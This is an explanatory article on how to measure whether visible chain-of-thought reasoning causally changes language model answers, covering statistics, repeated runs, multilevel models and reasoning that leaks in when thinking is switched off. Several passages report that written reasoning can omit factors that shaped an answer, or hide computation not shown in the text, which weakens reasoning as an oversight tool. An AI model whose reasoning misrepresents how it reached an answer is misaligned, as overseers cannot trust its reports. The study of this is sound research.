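# For which tasks does visible reasoning causally change model answers?

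## What does it mean for reasoning to change an answer?

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is text in which a language model works towards an answer before giving it. A direct answer is one given without this text. Reasoning changes the model's answer to some questions, while for others the model would have answered the same way without it. Telling these questions apart is a causal problem because it requires comparing the answers the same model would give with and without reasoning.

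The difference matters partly because reasoning takes time and money. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B needed 744 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question with reasoning, compared with 153 without it, to reach the same accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. The difference also matters because people read the reasoning to oversee models, which is less useful if the answer does not depend on the text.

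### How models came to reason in writing

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

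Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written, which is how reasoning can affect an answer. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, it is part of the input for everything that follows. The program can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt may differ. It can also always take the most probable token (greedy decoding).

Models wrote out intermediate steps before the term "chain of thought" was in use. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, cites the earlier "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who used them mainly on computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the prompting technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Prompts already commonly included a few sample questions and answers, and Wei and colleagues added a short worked solution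 before each sample answer. One of their test questions was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the samples had no worked solutions, but when they did, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On a large set of such word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the biggest models. On problems that take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than without them.

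A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the samples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. A second prompt then asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the same word problems but fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

In both papers, a prompt got the model to reason, and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, did not change. Many newer models have learned in training to reason before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to train them. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. Rules scored each response on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right markers, and training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely. For R1-Zero, the version trained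 only this way, the rules did not score the content of the reasoning. Its responses still grew longer during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

Some of these models have a thinking mode, which lets users turn the reasoning on or off. When a user turns it off in Qwen3, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the response and the model goes straight to the answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). Such switches are now common. Of the 21 open models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video as well as text, 13 have an official one.

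A switch that turns a model's reasoning on and off makes the effect of reasoning easier to measure, because the weights are the same in both modes. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of different training. The comparison within one model is still imperfect, since the model learned its two modes from different sets of examples, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

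### One item under two conditions

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) set out the standard way to write such a comparison, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one under treatment and one under control, and the treatment's effect on that unit is the difference between them. Here the unit is an item (one question in a test set), and the treatment is reasoning.

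Because sampling is random, an item has a probability of a correct answer under each condition and not a fixed outcome. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, allow for the same thing in medicine: their patient Zeus might have a 90 per cent chance of dying with a heart transplant and a 10 per cent chance without. Write pᵢ(1) for the probability that the model answers item i correctly with reasoning, and pᵢ(0) for the probability without it. Then:

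- item effect: τᵢ = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)
- average effect over n items: (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n
- conditional effect: τ(x) = the mean of τᵢ over the items that have feature x

Take the apples, and beside them a question that only calls for recall. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Item | With reasoning | Without | Item effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many apples does the cafeteria have? | 0.95 | 0.25 | +0.70 |
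| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The average effect is +0.35, but the conditional effect is +0.70 for items that need arithmetic and zero for items that need recall. If the test had nine recall items like this one for every arithmetic item, the average would drop to +0.07 with no change in the model. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot between units, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about.

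This is worth remembering because most published results are averages over a handful of public test sets:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems like the one about apples, 1,319 of them in the test portion.
- MATH: harder problems from school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
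- BIG-Bench Hard: 23 tasks on which earlier models did badly, many of them involving counting, logic or following a procedure.

MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard mix very different kinds of item, so their averages hide the most variation between items. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) reports that reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic, which is a claim about conditional effects, that is, effects on particular kinds of task.

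### Running the same question twice

In medicine, nobody can directly observe a treatment's effect on an individual patient, because a patient who receives a new heart cannot also go without one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Clinical trials instead estimate the average effect by assigning patients at random and comparing group averages.

Holland also describes a case where the problem hardly matters. To learn what a light switch does, one flicks it and looks. This works if the room would respond the same way at another time (temporal stability) and if the first trial doesn't affect the second (causal transience). People seldom meet these conditions, but a model with fixed weights does, as long as every run starts from an empty conversation. A researcher can ask it the apple question a hundred times with reasoning and a hundred times without, and no run will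 affect another. Even ordinary benchmark reports use some repetition. The Qwen developers, for example, ran each GPQA-Diamond question ten times and each problem from a mathematics competition 64 times.

So item effects can be measured here, though they usually can't be in medicine. Repeated runs don't remove every difficulty. A company may update a hosted model without changing its name, which violates temporal stability. Greedy decoding, which Kojima and colleagues used, gives one fixed answer per condition, so an item effect can only be −1, 0 or +1, and a near-tie looks the same as a certainty. Item effects also describe many runs rather than single responses. If a model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time in both conditions, we can't tell whether a particular correct response would have been wrong without its reasoning.

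The hardest part of the definition to pin down is what "without reasoning" means. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other condition, and Hernán and Robins add that an effect is not well defined when the treatment comes in several versions with different results. There are many ways to stop a model from reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tested StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with two wordings of the prompt that asks for the final answer. With one wording, direct answers were right 12.7 per cent of the time and reasoned answers 54.8 per cent. With the other, the figures were 54.3 and 52.3 per cent. Reasoning therefore added 42 points or took away two, depending on the wording. A score of 12.7 per cent on yes-or-no questions is far below guessing, so the model was presumably failing to give a usable answer.

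Thinking modes have the same weakness in a milder form. For several models in *S1Arena-MM*, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with thinking on and an empty thought supplied than with thinking off, although the model wrote no reasoning in either case.

### A changed answer is not always a better one

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the correct option on a multiple-choice item is C. Without reasoning, the model picks A in 80 per cent of runs and C in 20 per cent. With reasoning, it picks B in 80 per cent and C in 20 per cent. The item effect is zero because accuracy is the same in both conditions, even though reasoning has changed most of the answers.

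Answer change captures this. Let Pᵢ(a | 1) be the probability that the model gives answer a to item i with reasoning, and Pᵢ(a | 0) the probability without it. A common measure of the distance between the two is

Dᵢ = ½ Σₐ |Pᵢ(a | 1) − Pᵢ(a | 0)|

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the example it is 0.8. Dᵢ can never be smaller than the size of the item effect, because the probability of the correct answer cannot move further than the distribution it belongs to. It can be much larger. For someone who wants better answers the item effect is the number to look at, but for someone asking whether the reasoning had any influence it can badly understate the case.

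A treatment can change individual outcomes even when its average effect is zero. In Hernán and Robins's table of Zeus's extended family, ten of the twenty people would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save another six. Gains and losses can also cancel when the average is taken over models instead of items. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a set of quantum-programming exercises, three of the 16 models got their best scores with chain-of-thought prompting, but it tended to lower the scores of models without special training for reasoning. These differences largely cancel in the mean pass rate, which was 56.3 per cent with chain of thought and 55.4 per cent with a plain prompt.

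An item effect cannot exceed 1 − pᵢ(0), so a model that already answers well has little to gain from thinking. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 96.1 per cent on an exact-match measure with thinking off and 97.6 per cent with it on. Thinking raised the score by only 1.5 points but cut errors by more than a third. The researchers judged this improvement not worth the extra computing and delay, and kept thinking off for their main experiments.

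### Having the text, using its words, and computing from it

So far we have discussed the presence effect, which is how a model's answers change when it is allowed to reason. People who say that reasoning "matters" often mean that the content of the reasoning affects the answer. Testing this means keeping the reasoning in place and altering its content. Any resulting change in the answer is a content effect.

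Wei and colleagues tested whether written reasoning improved accuracy through its content or only through the extra computation that comes with extra tokens. They had the models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. The gain also disappeared when the models gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, when the text could no longer influence the answer. For those models on that task, accuracy improved only when useful words came before the answer.

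*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports experiments that gave a model a question along with a finished reasoning text, which was held fixed. Accuracy was 49.9 per cent with the question alone and 84.2 per cent with the full text. Most of the benefit came from the words themselves and from short stretches of text, while the overall order of the steps contributed little. The content of the text therefore had a large effect, but one would expect the order to matter more if the model were following an argument from beginning to end.

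Presence and content effects can each occur without the other. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the presence effect is zero because it answers Canberra with or without reasoning. If someone pastes in reasoning that argues for Sydney, though, the model may well answer Sydney, which would be a large content effect. Conversely, a model may need to write out a long calculation, yet give the same answer after an experimenter corrupts one step, because it recovers in later steps.

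Neither effect shows whether the model computed its answer from the text or through another internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter a few lines later without mentioning the mistake. The correct value must have come from a computation missing from the written steps.

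Studies of models' internals suggest that a model can use its written reasoning and another route to an answer at the same time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which a model followed the written procedure while also taking a shortcut to the answer, and the two paths joined in its later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that models use their written tokens as a kind of external memory while other pathways run in parallel. If so, even a single answer may not come entirely from the text or entirely from another route.

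Researchers can estimate how much of an influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) added a hint towards one option to the question. The hint could change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. One way to separate these paths is to remove the hint from the question but supply the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there. Part of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so a chain of thought can help produce an answer while omitting something that influenced it.

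## How is the effect measured on one question and on a whole task?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so running the same question many times with and without reasoning gives only an estimate of reasoning's effect on that question. An effect found on one set of questions may not hold on another.

### Running the experiment

The researcher first fixes the items, the settings for the two conditions, and k, the number of runs per item in each condition. Alternating between the conditions is sensible with a hosted model, because an unannounced update partway through the runs would then affect both.

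A program then extracts the final answer from each response and marks it right or wrong. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. Here the sample should include responses from both conditions, because a program that misreads more answers in one condition will create a false difference between them.

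Finally, the researcher subtracts one success rate from the other for each item. Only the items are paired, so the seventh run with reasoning does not correspond to the seventh run without it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the noise from random sampling by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), which makes a near-tie look like a certainty. If success rates on true-or-false items were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each rate to 0 or 1 would triple the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature would also change the effect under study, and it may not remove the noise. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, report that some models' outputs vary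 even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, Miller notes, the researcher can read the probability of the correct letter from the model instead of sampling answers. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final letter depends on which of countless possible reasoning texts comes before it.

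### The effect on one item

The estimated item effect is the difference between the two observed success rates:

τ̂ᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1) − p̂ᵢ(0)

The hats mark estimates, as opposed to the true probabilities. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's chance error, is

SE(τ̂ᵢ) = √( [pᵢ(1)(1 − pᵢ(1)) + pᵢ(0)(1 − pᵢ(0))] / k )

Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. The two variances add because the runs are independent, and averaging over k runs divides them by k.

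Suppose a model gets an item right half the time with or without reasoning, so reasoning has no effect on its accuracy. With one run per condition, there is a one-in-four chance that the direct answer is wrong and the reasoned one right, which looks like help, and the same chance of the reverse, which looks like harm. On a test of 200 such items, reasoning would seem to help on about 50 and hurt on about 50. Any study that counts helped and hurt items from single runs will include chance differences like these.

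A single pair of runs shows apparent help with probability pᵢ(1)(1 − pᵢ(0)) and apparent harm with probability pᵢ(0)(1 − pᵢ(1)). The first probability minus the second is the item effect, pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0). So even with one pair of runs per item, the net count of flips is an unbiased estimate of the total effect over a test, but the separate counts of apparent help and harm are biased estimates of how many items reasoning helps and hurts.

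Ten runs per condition is still a small sample. The standard error for the item above is √(0.5/10), or 0.22, and about 23 of the 200 items would show a gap of 40 points or more by chance. The table gives the worst case, where both success rates are one half.

| Runs per condition | Standard error of the item effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.05 |

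Items that the model nearly always gets right or wrong need fewer runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that stops sampling an item once its results look consistent and uses the remaining runs on the uncertain ones.

The formula fails at the extremes, though. If all ten runs succeed in both conditions, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the effect were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend other intervals for small samples. One of them, the Wilson interval, runs from 72 to 100 per cent for ten successes out of ten, so the true success rates in the two conditions could still differ.

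Large effects on single questions can be detected with enough runs. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times per condition. Two of their four prompts differed only in whether they opened with "Please" or "I order you". GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions differed by up to 60 points between these two prompts. Some questions favored "Please" and others "I order you", and the differences balanced out over the full set. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, so chance cannot explain a 60-point gap, even for the most extreme of 198 questions. As with the StrategyQA prompts, an effect measured on one question with one prompt per condition may partly be an effect of the wording. Only testing several wordings per condition can separate the effect of the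 condition from that of the wording.

### The average over a test

The average effect is easier to measure, because errors on individual items largely cancel. If the model again gets each of 200 items right half the time in both conditions, ten runs per condition give a standard error of 22 points for each item's effect but only 1.6 points for the average. With a single run per condition, the standard error of the average is 5 points. An experiment can therefore measure the average fairly well while providing almost no information about any particular item.

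Those figures hold only if the 200 items are all that anyone cares about. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models, published by the US standards agency in 2026, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to effects. For the wider population, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = s / √n

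where s is the standard deviation of the n estimated item effects. It is larger whenever true effects differ between items, since another draw of items would have had a different average.

Miller and others urge researchers to compute s from the paired differences, because items that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. Treating the two accuracy scores as if they came from separate tests ignores this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Comparisons of one model in two conditions should benefit in the same way, but less so if reasoning changes which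 items are hard.

Repeating runs lets a test detect smaller differences, but only up to a limit. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, infinitely many runs would lower it only to 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

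Published error bars are often too narrow, and some results have none. Two test runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports intervals on paired differences and does not compute statistics for fewer than 15 items.

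To support a claim that reasoning makes no difference, the whole interval for the difference should lie inside bounds set beforehand, say two points either way. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because it may just be wide. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, the standard error with GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions cannot fall below 2.4 points, so that benchmark alone could not support the claim for the wider population of questions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser rule, under which two models count as equivalent if the interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. That rule is risky, because scarce data can make one interval wide enough to contain the other even when the models differ.

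### How much item effects really vary

An average effect of 20 points could mean that every item gains 20 points, or that half gain 40 and the rest nothing. The spread of the estimated item effects should distinguish these cases, but noise inflates it. Because chance errors are independent of the true effects, the variances add:

variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + average sampling variance

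A researcher can therefore estimate the true variance by subtraction:

σ̂² = s² − (1/n) Σᵢ [p̂ᵢ(1)(1 − p̂ᵢ(1)) + p̂ᵢ(0)(1 − p̂ᵢ(0))] / (k − 1)

The divisor is k − 1 instead of k because estimating the success rate from a few runs makes the results look slightly more consistent than they are.

Suppose half the items have a success rate of 0.5 in both conditions, while the other half rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The true effects are 0 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten runs per condition, the average sampling variance is 0.046, so the estimated effects will have a variance of about 0.086 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Subtracting 0.046 from the variance of the estimates recovers the true variance. With a single run per condition, the observed standard deviation would be 0.71, and the subtraction would be impossible because k − 1 is zero and the variation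 between an item's runs can't be estimated.

The correction matters even in large tests because noise inflates every question's contribution, and adding questions does not remove this error. When Wang estimated the corresponding variance for pairs of models from five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70 per cent even with 2,000 questions.

Tasks with the same average accuracy can differ in how much accuracy varies from question to question. NIST describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Applying the same method to the effect of reasoning, rather than to accuracy, would show whether a modest average effect includes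 large gains on a few questions.

### Measuring answer change

The measure Dᵢ from the previous section is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two answer distributions. To estimate it, a researcher groups equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "1/2", and puts each group's observed shares into the formula.

Estimates of Dᵢ are too high on average in small samples. Dᵢ uses absolute values, so chance differences between two batches always add to it, whereas chance errors in item effects can be positive or negative and cancel over many items. Suppose a model picks each of four options a quarter of the time in both conditions, so the true distance is 0. The estimate will average 0.75 with one run per condition, 0.30 with ten and about 0.10 with a hundred.

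The noise floor is the distance measured when nothing has changed. To find it, the researcher runs the direct-answer condition twice and computes the distance between the two batches, then does the same for the reasoning condition. The batches must be as large as those in the main comparison, because smaller ones would give a higher floor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

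Subtracting the floor from the estimated distance overcorrects when the real change is large. In the earlier example, reasoning moved 80 per cent of the answers from A to B, for a true distance of 0.8. With ten runs per condition, the estimate averages 0.87 and the floor is 0.14, so subtraction would give 0.73. It is safer to test whether the distance exceeds what chance would produce. The researcher pools the answers from both conditions, repeatedly shuffles them into two new batches, and checks how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart as the real ones.

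### Points and odds

So far the item effect has been a difference in percentage points. Another common scale uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio is the odds with reasoning divided by the odds without it. The choice of scale can reverse a ranking of tasks:

| Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Share of errors removed |
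|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.50 | 20% |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 1.74 | 40% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 10.1 | 90% |

In points, reasoning helps most on the first task, but in odds it helps least there. Both columns are correct. Points show how many more questions out of a hundred the model gets right, which is what matters to someone deciding whether the extra tokens are worth buying. Odds partly account for how little room a task leaves for improvement, but they make tiny differences near 100 per cent look very large. A claim that reasoning helps "more" on one kind of task is safest when it holds on both scales, and readers can only check this if a study reports accuracy with and without reasoning as well as the gain.

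The odds ratio for a whole task can also differ from the odds ratio for every item in it. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 on one item and from 0.1 to 0.5 on another. The odds ratio is 9 for each item, but average accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.7, an odds ratio of only 5.4. The gain is 40 percentage points for each item and for the average.

Neither scale can measure the effect well on a test that is much too easy, which leaves no room for a gain, or much too hard. If a model fails every item in both conditions, the measured effect is zero, but that is weak evidence about easier questions of the same type. Guessing sets a practical floor of about 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test. Some newer tests have many items at both extremes. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes results on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, where models solved some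 tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that allowed for this clumping fitted the data better than one that did not. On such a test, the average effect comes mostly from the tasks in between.

### Why the number of datasets matters

Items from one source tend to behave alike, so each additional one adds less information than an item from elsewhere. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. If a test takes m items from each source, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

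design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this correlation affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of grade-school word problems from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95 per cent intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only about half the time.

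For a claim about a kind of task, such as "reasoning helps in mathematics", the relevant source of uncertainty is variation between datasets. Suppose reasoning adds 5, 8, 12, 15 and 20 points on five mathematics datasets with 1,000 items each, for an average of 12. If single-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, an interval that treats the 5,000 items as independent is 12 ± 1.4, while one based on the five dataset averages is 12 ± 7.3. The correlation between items in the same dataset is only about 0.013, but with 1,000 items per dataset the design effect is about 14, so the 5,000 items provide as much information as about 360 independent ones. Adding items to the same five datasets would hardly narrow the wider interval. More studies of those datasets wouldn't help either, because even a hundred papers that all use GSM8K cover only one dataset.

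### Multilevel models

A multilevel model handles all these layers at once. Luettgau and colleagues set out such models for AI evaluations, with repeated runs inside items, items inside subdomains, and subdomains inside domains. A version for the effect of reasoning might look like this, with t = 1 for runs with reasoning and t = 0 for runs without:

- log-odds of a correct answer to item i = αᵢ + βᵢt
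- βᵢ ~ Normal(β of its dataset, σ² for items)
- β of a dataset ~ Normal(β of its category, σ² for datasets)
- β of a category ~ Normal(overall β, σ² for categories)

The term αᵢ sets how easy the item is without reasoning, and βᵢ is the effect of reasoning in log-odds. The sign ~ means "comes from the distribution". Each σ² measures how much the effects vary at that level, and the model estimates all of them together.

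Because the levels share information, the model pulls noisy estimates towards the average of their group, which is known as shrinkage or partial pooling. The arithmetic is easiest to see in points. If σ² is the true variance of item effects in a dataset and SE² is the sampling variance of one item's estimate, then

shrunken estimate = group average + w × (raw estimate − group average), where w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

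The dataset from before has an average effect of 0.2, a true variance of 0.04 and, with ten runs, a sampling variance of 0.046. An item that goes from four successes to nine has a raw effect of 0.5. Its weight w is 0.47, so the shrunken estimate is 0.34. With a hundred runs and the same raw effect, the weight would be 0.90 and the estimate 0.47. The fewer the runs, the more the estimate depends on similar items. Shrinkage also moderates the most extreme results, which are usually the most affected by chance, but it does not fully correct for searching through many subgroups.

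Multilevel models also stop large datasets from dominating the overall score. Luettgau and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47 per cent on 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent on 6,768 reading items. A plain average over all the items is about 78 per cent. Using a multilevel model, they estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains.

Data from only two domains, however, provide very little information about how much domains vary in general. The estimate of that variance depends heavily on the prior, the range of values the researcher considered plausible before seeing the results. The same would be true of a comparison between two categories, such as symbolic tasks and all others. In that case, more reliable evidence comes from comparing individual datasets to see whether most of those in one category show larger effects than most of those in the other.

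## What makes the comparison misleading?

More runs and datasets reduce chance error, but they can't fix a comparison whose two conditions don't differ as intended. The most basic problem is that a model may keep reasoning after a researcher has switched reasoning off.

### Reasoning with thinking off

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, examined what models write when they are supposed to answer directly. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems, with two test sets for each format. They used six settings:

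- thinking on
- thinking off
- thinking off, with the instruction "Think step by step"
- thinking off, with a short lead-in allowed but no explanation
- thinking off, with a strict instruction to give only the final answer
- thinking off, with the opening words of the answer supplied for the model to complete (four models only)

They scored the text before each answer in three ways. The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain only an answer. A relevance score, computed by another model, measures how closely the text relates to the question. The explicit inference rate is the share of responses in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, found at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question doesn't count. On a sample of 600 responses, five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8 per cent of the time.

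With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit inference in 99.9 per cent of its open-ended responses. Across all six models, this rate depended heavily on the answer format. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a true effect of 30 points.

| Answer format | Explicit inference, thinking off | Explicit inference, strict instruction | A 30-point effect, measured with thinking off |
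|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 28.5 points |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 16.3 points |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% | 0.1 points |

The measured effect shrinks when models reason in the direct condition, because those runs also benefit from reasoning. If models reason in 10 per cent of direct runs, and reasoning helps as much there as elsewhere, a 30-point effect is measured as 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. If they reason in 90 per cent of direct runs, it is measured as 3 points. A researcher comparing two kinds of question with these different rates would report a large difference even though both benefit equally from reasoning.

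The open-ended problems were all mathematical, so either the format or the subject could have caused the leakage. Lei and colleagues found that both matter. When they asked Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions in three formats, its explicit inference rate was 37 per cent for yes-or-no, 87 per cent for multiple-choice and 90 per cent for open-ended questions. On MMLU, where every question is multiple-choice, the same model's rate was 60 per cent in science and mathematics and 4 per cent in the humanities. Leakage is therefore heaviest in the subjects where people expect reasoning to help most, so a study that relies on the switch will tend to understate how much more reasoning helps in mathematics than in other subjects.

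Stricter instructions reduce leakage but also lower accuracy. In the five models whose thinking can be turned fully off, the strict instruction raised the share of answer-only responses to open-ended problems from near zero to about 40 per cent, and mean accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed.

The apparent effect of reasoning on Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score depends heavily on the choice of direct condition. The model scored 93.1 per cent with thinking on and 93.4 per cent with it off, which suggests that reasoning makes no difference. But under the strict instruction, it gave bare answers 93 per cent of the time and its score fell to 44.4 per cent. Qwen3-4B never gave a bare answer under the same instruction, and its score stayed at 90 per cent.

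Supplying the opening words of the answer lowered accuracy even more, from a mean of 83.8 to 32.8 per cent on open-ended problems across four models. Part of the drop was a formatting failure, since about a third of DeepSeek's responses in this setting, across all formats, had no usable first answer.

Other experiments with Qwen3 have the same problem. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model found reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of the responses that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Responses averaged 6,324 tokens with it on and still averaged 1,405 with it off. Experiments like these are closer to comparing long reasoning with short reasoning than to comparing reasoning with none. Althoubi also describes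 how another researcher, Bahuguna, tried to turn off thinking in a hosted model. The provider accepted the setting but ignored it, so any comparison would have found no effect.

Researchers should therefore read a sample of direct responses before computing any effect and report the leakage rate for each kind of question. For multiple-choice questions, Miller's method prevents leakage by reading the letter probabilities.

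### Correcting for leakage

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients in the control group get hold of the drug. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by treating the assignment as an instrument, which is something that changes who receives the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. In this case, the instrument is the thinking switch:

effect of reasoning = (accuracy with switch on − accuracy with switch off) / (share of runs that reason with switch on − share with switch off)

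In the example above, this gives 27 / 0.9 = 30 points with 10 per cent leakage and 3 / 0.1 = 30 with 90 per cent, so the false difference disappears. The result describes only the runs in which the switch determines whether the model reasons. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) explains this by sorting units according to the treatment they would receive under each assignment. The method provides no information about questions that the model reasons about whatever the setting.

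The correction depends on the exclusion assumption, which *Selection bias when using instrumental variable methods to compare two treatments* (2015) defines as the instrument having no direct effect on the outcome. For a thinking switch, this means the setting can change accuracy only by changing whether the model reasons.

Wang and colleagues' results show that this can fail badly. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3 per cent with thinking on and 24.0 per cent with it off, while the judge found reasoning in 98 per cent of the thinking-off responses. Dividing the 39-point difference by 2 per cent gives an effect of almost 2,000 points, but no effect can exceed 100, so the switch must have changed something besides whether reasoning appeared. One obvious candidate is the length of the reasoning, which averaged about 11,400 tokens with thinking on and 4,100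 with it off.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect accuracy directly. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of spatial questions about images, repeating the question before a direct answer, with no written reasoning, changed five models' accuracy by between −3.9 and +2.6 points. With 90 per cent leakage, the correction would turn a one-point effect of this kind into ten points. Correcting separately for each kind of question may not help, since *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) warns that grouping can amplify the bias when the exclusion assumption fails. Reporting the uncorrected effect of the switch alongside the leakage rate is safer.

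### Answers that a program cannot read

A model can produce the correct answer and still get no credit because the scoring program can't find it. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) describes a small model that gave readable answers to only 28 of 100 questions. Its accuracy was 8 per cent on all 100 questions and 28.6 per cent on those 28. The higher figure can't fairly replace the lower one, because the 28 questions may be unusually easy.

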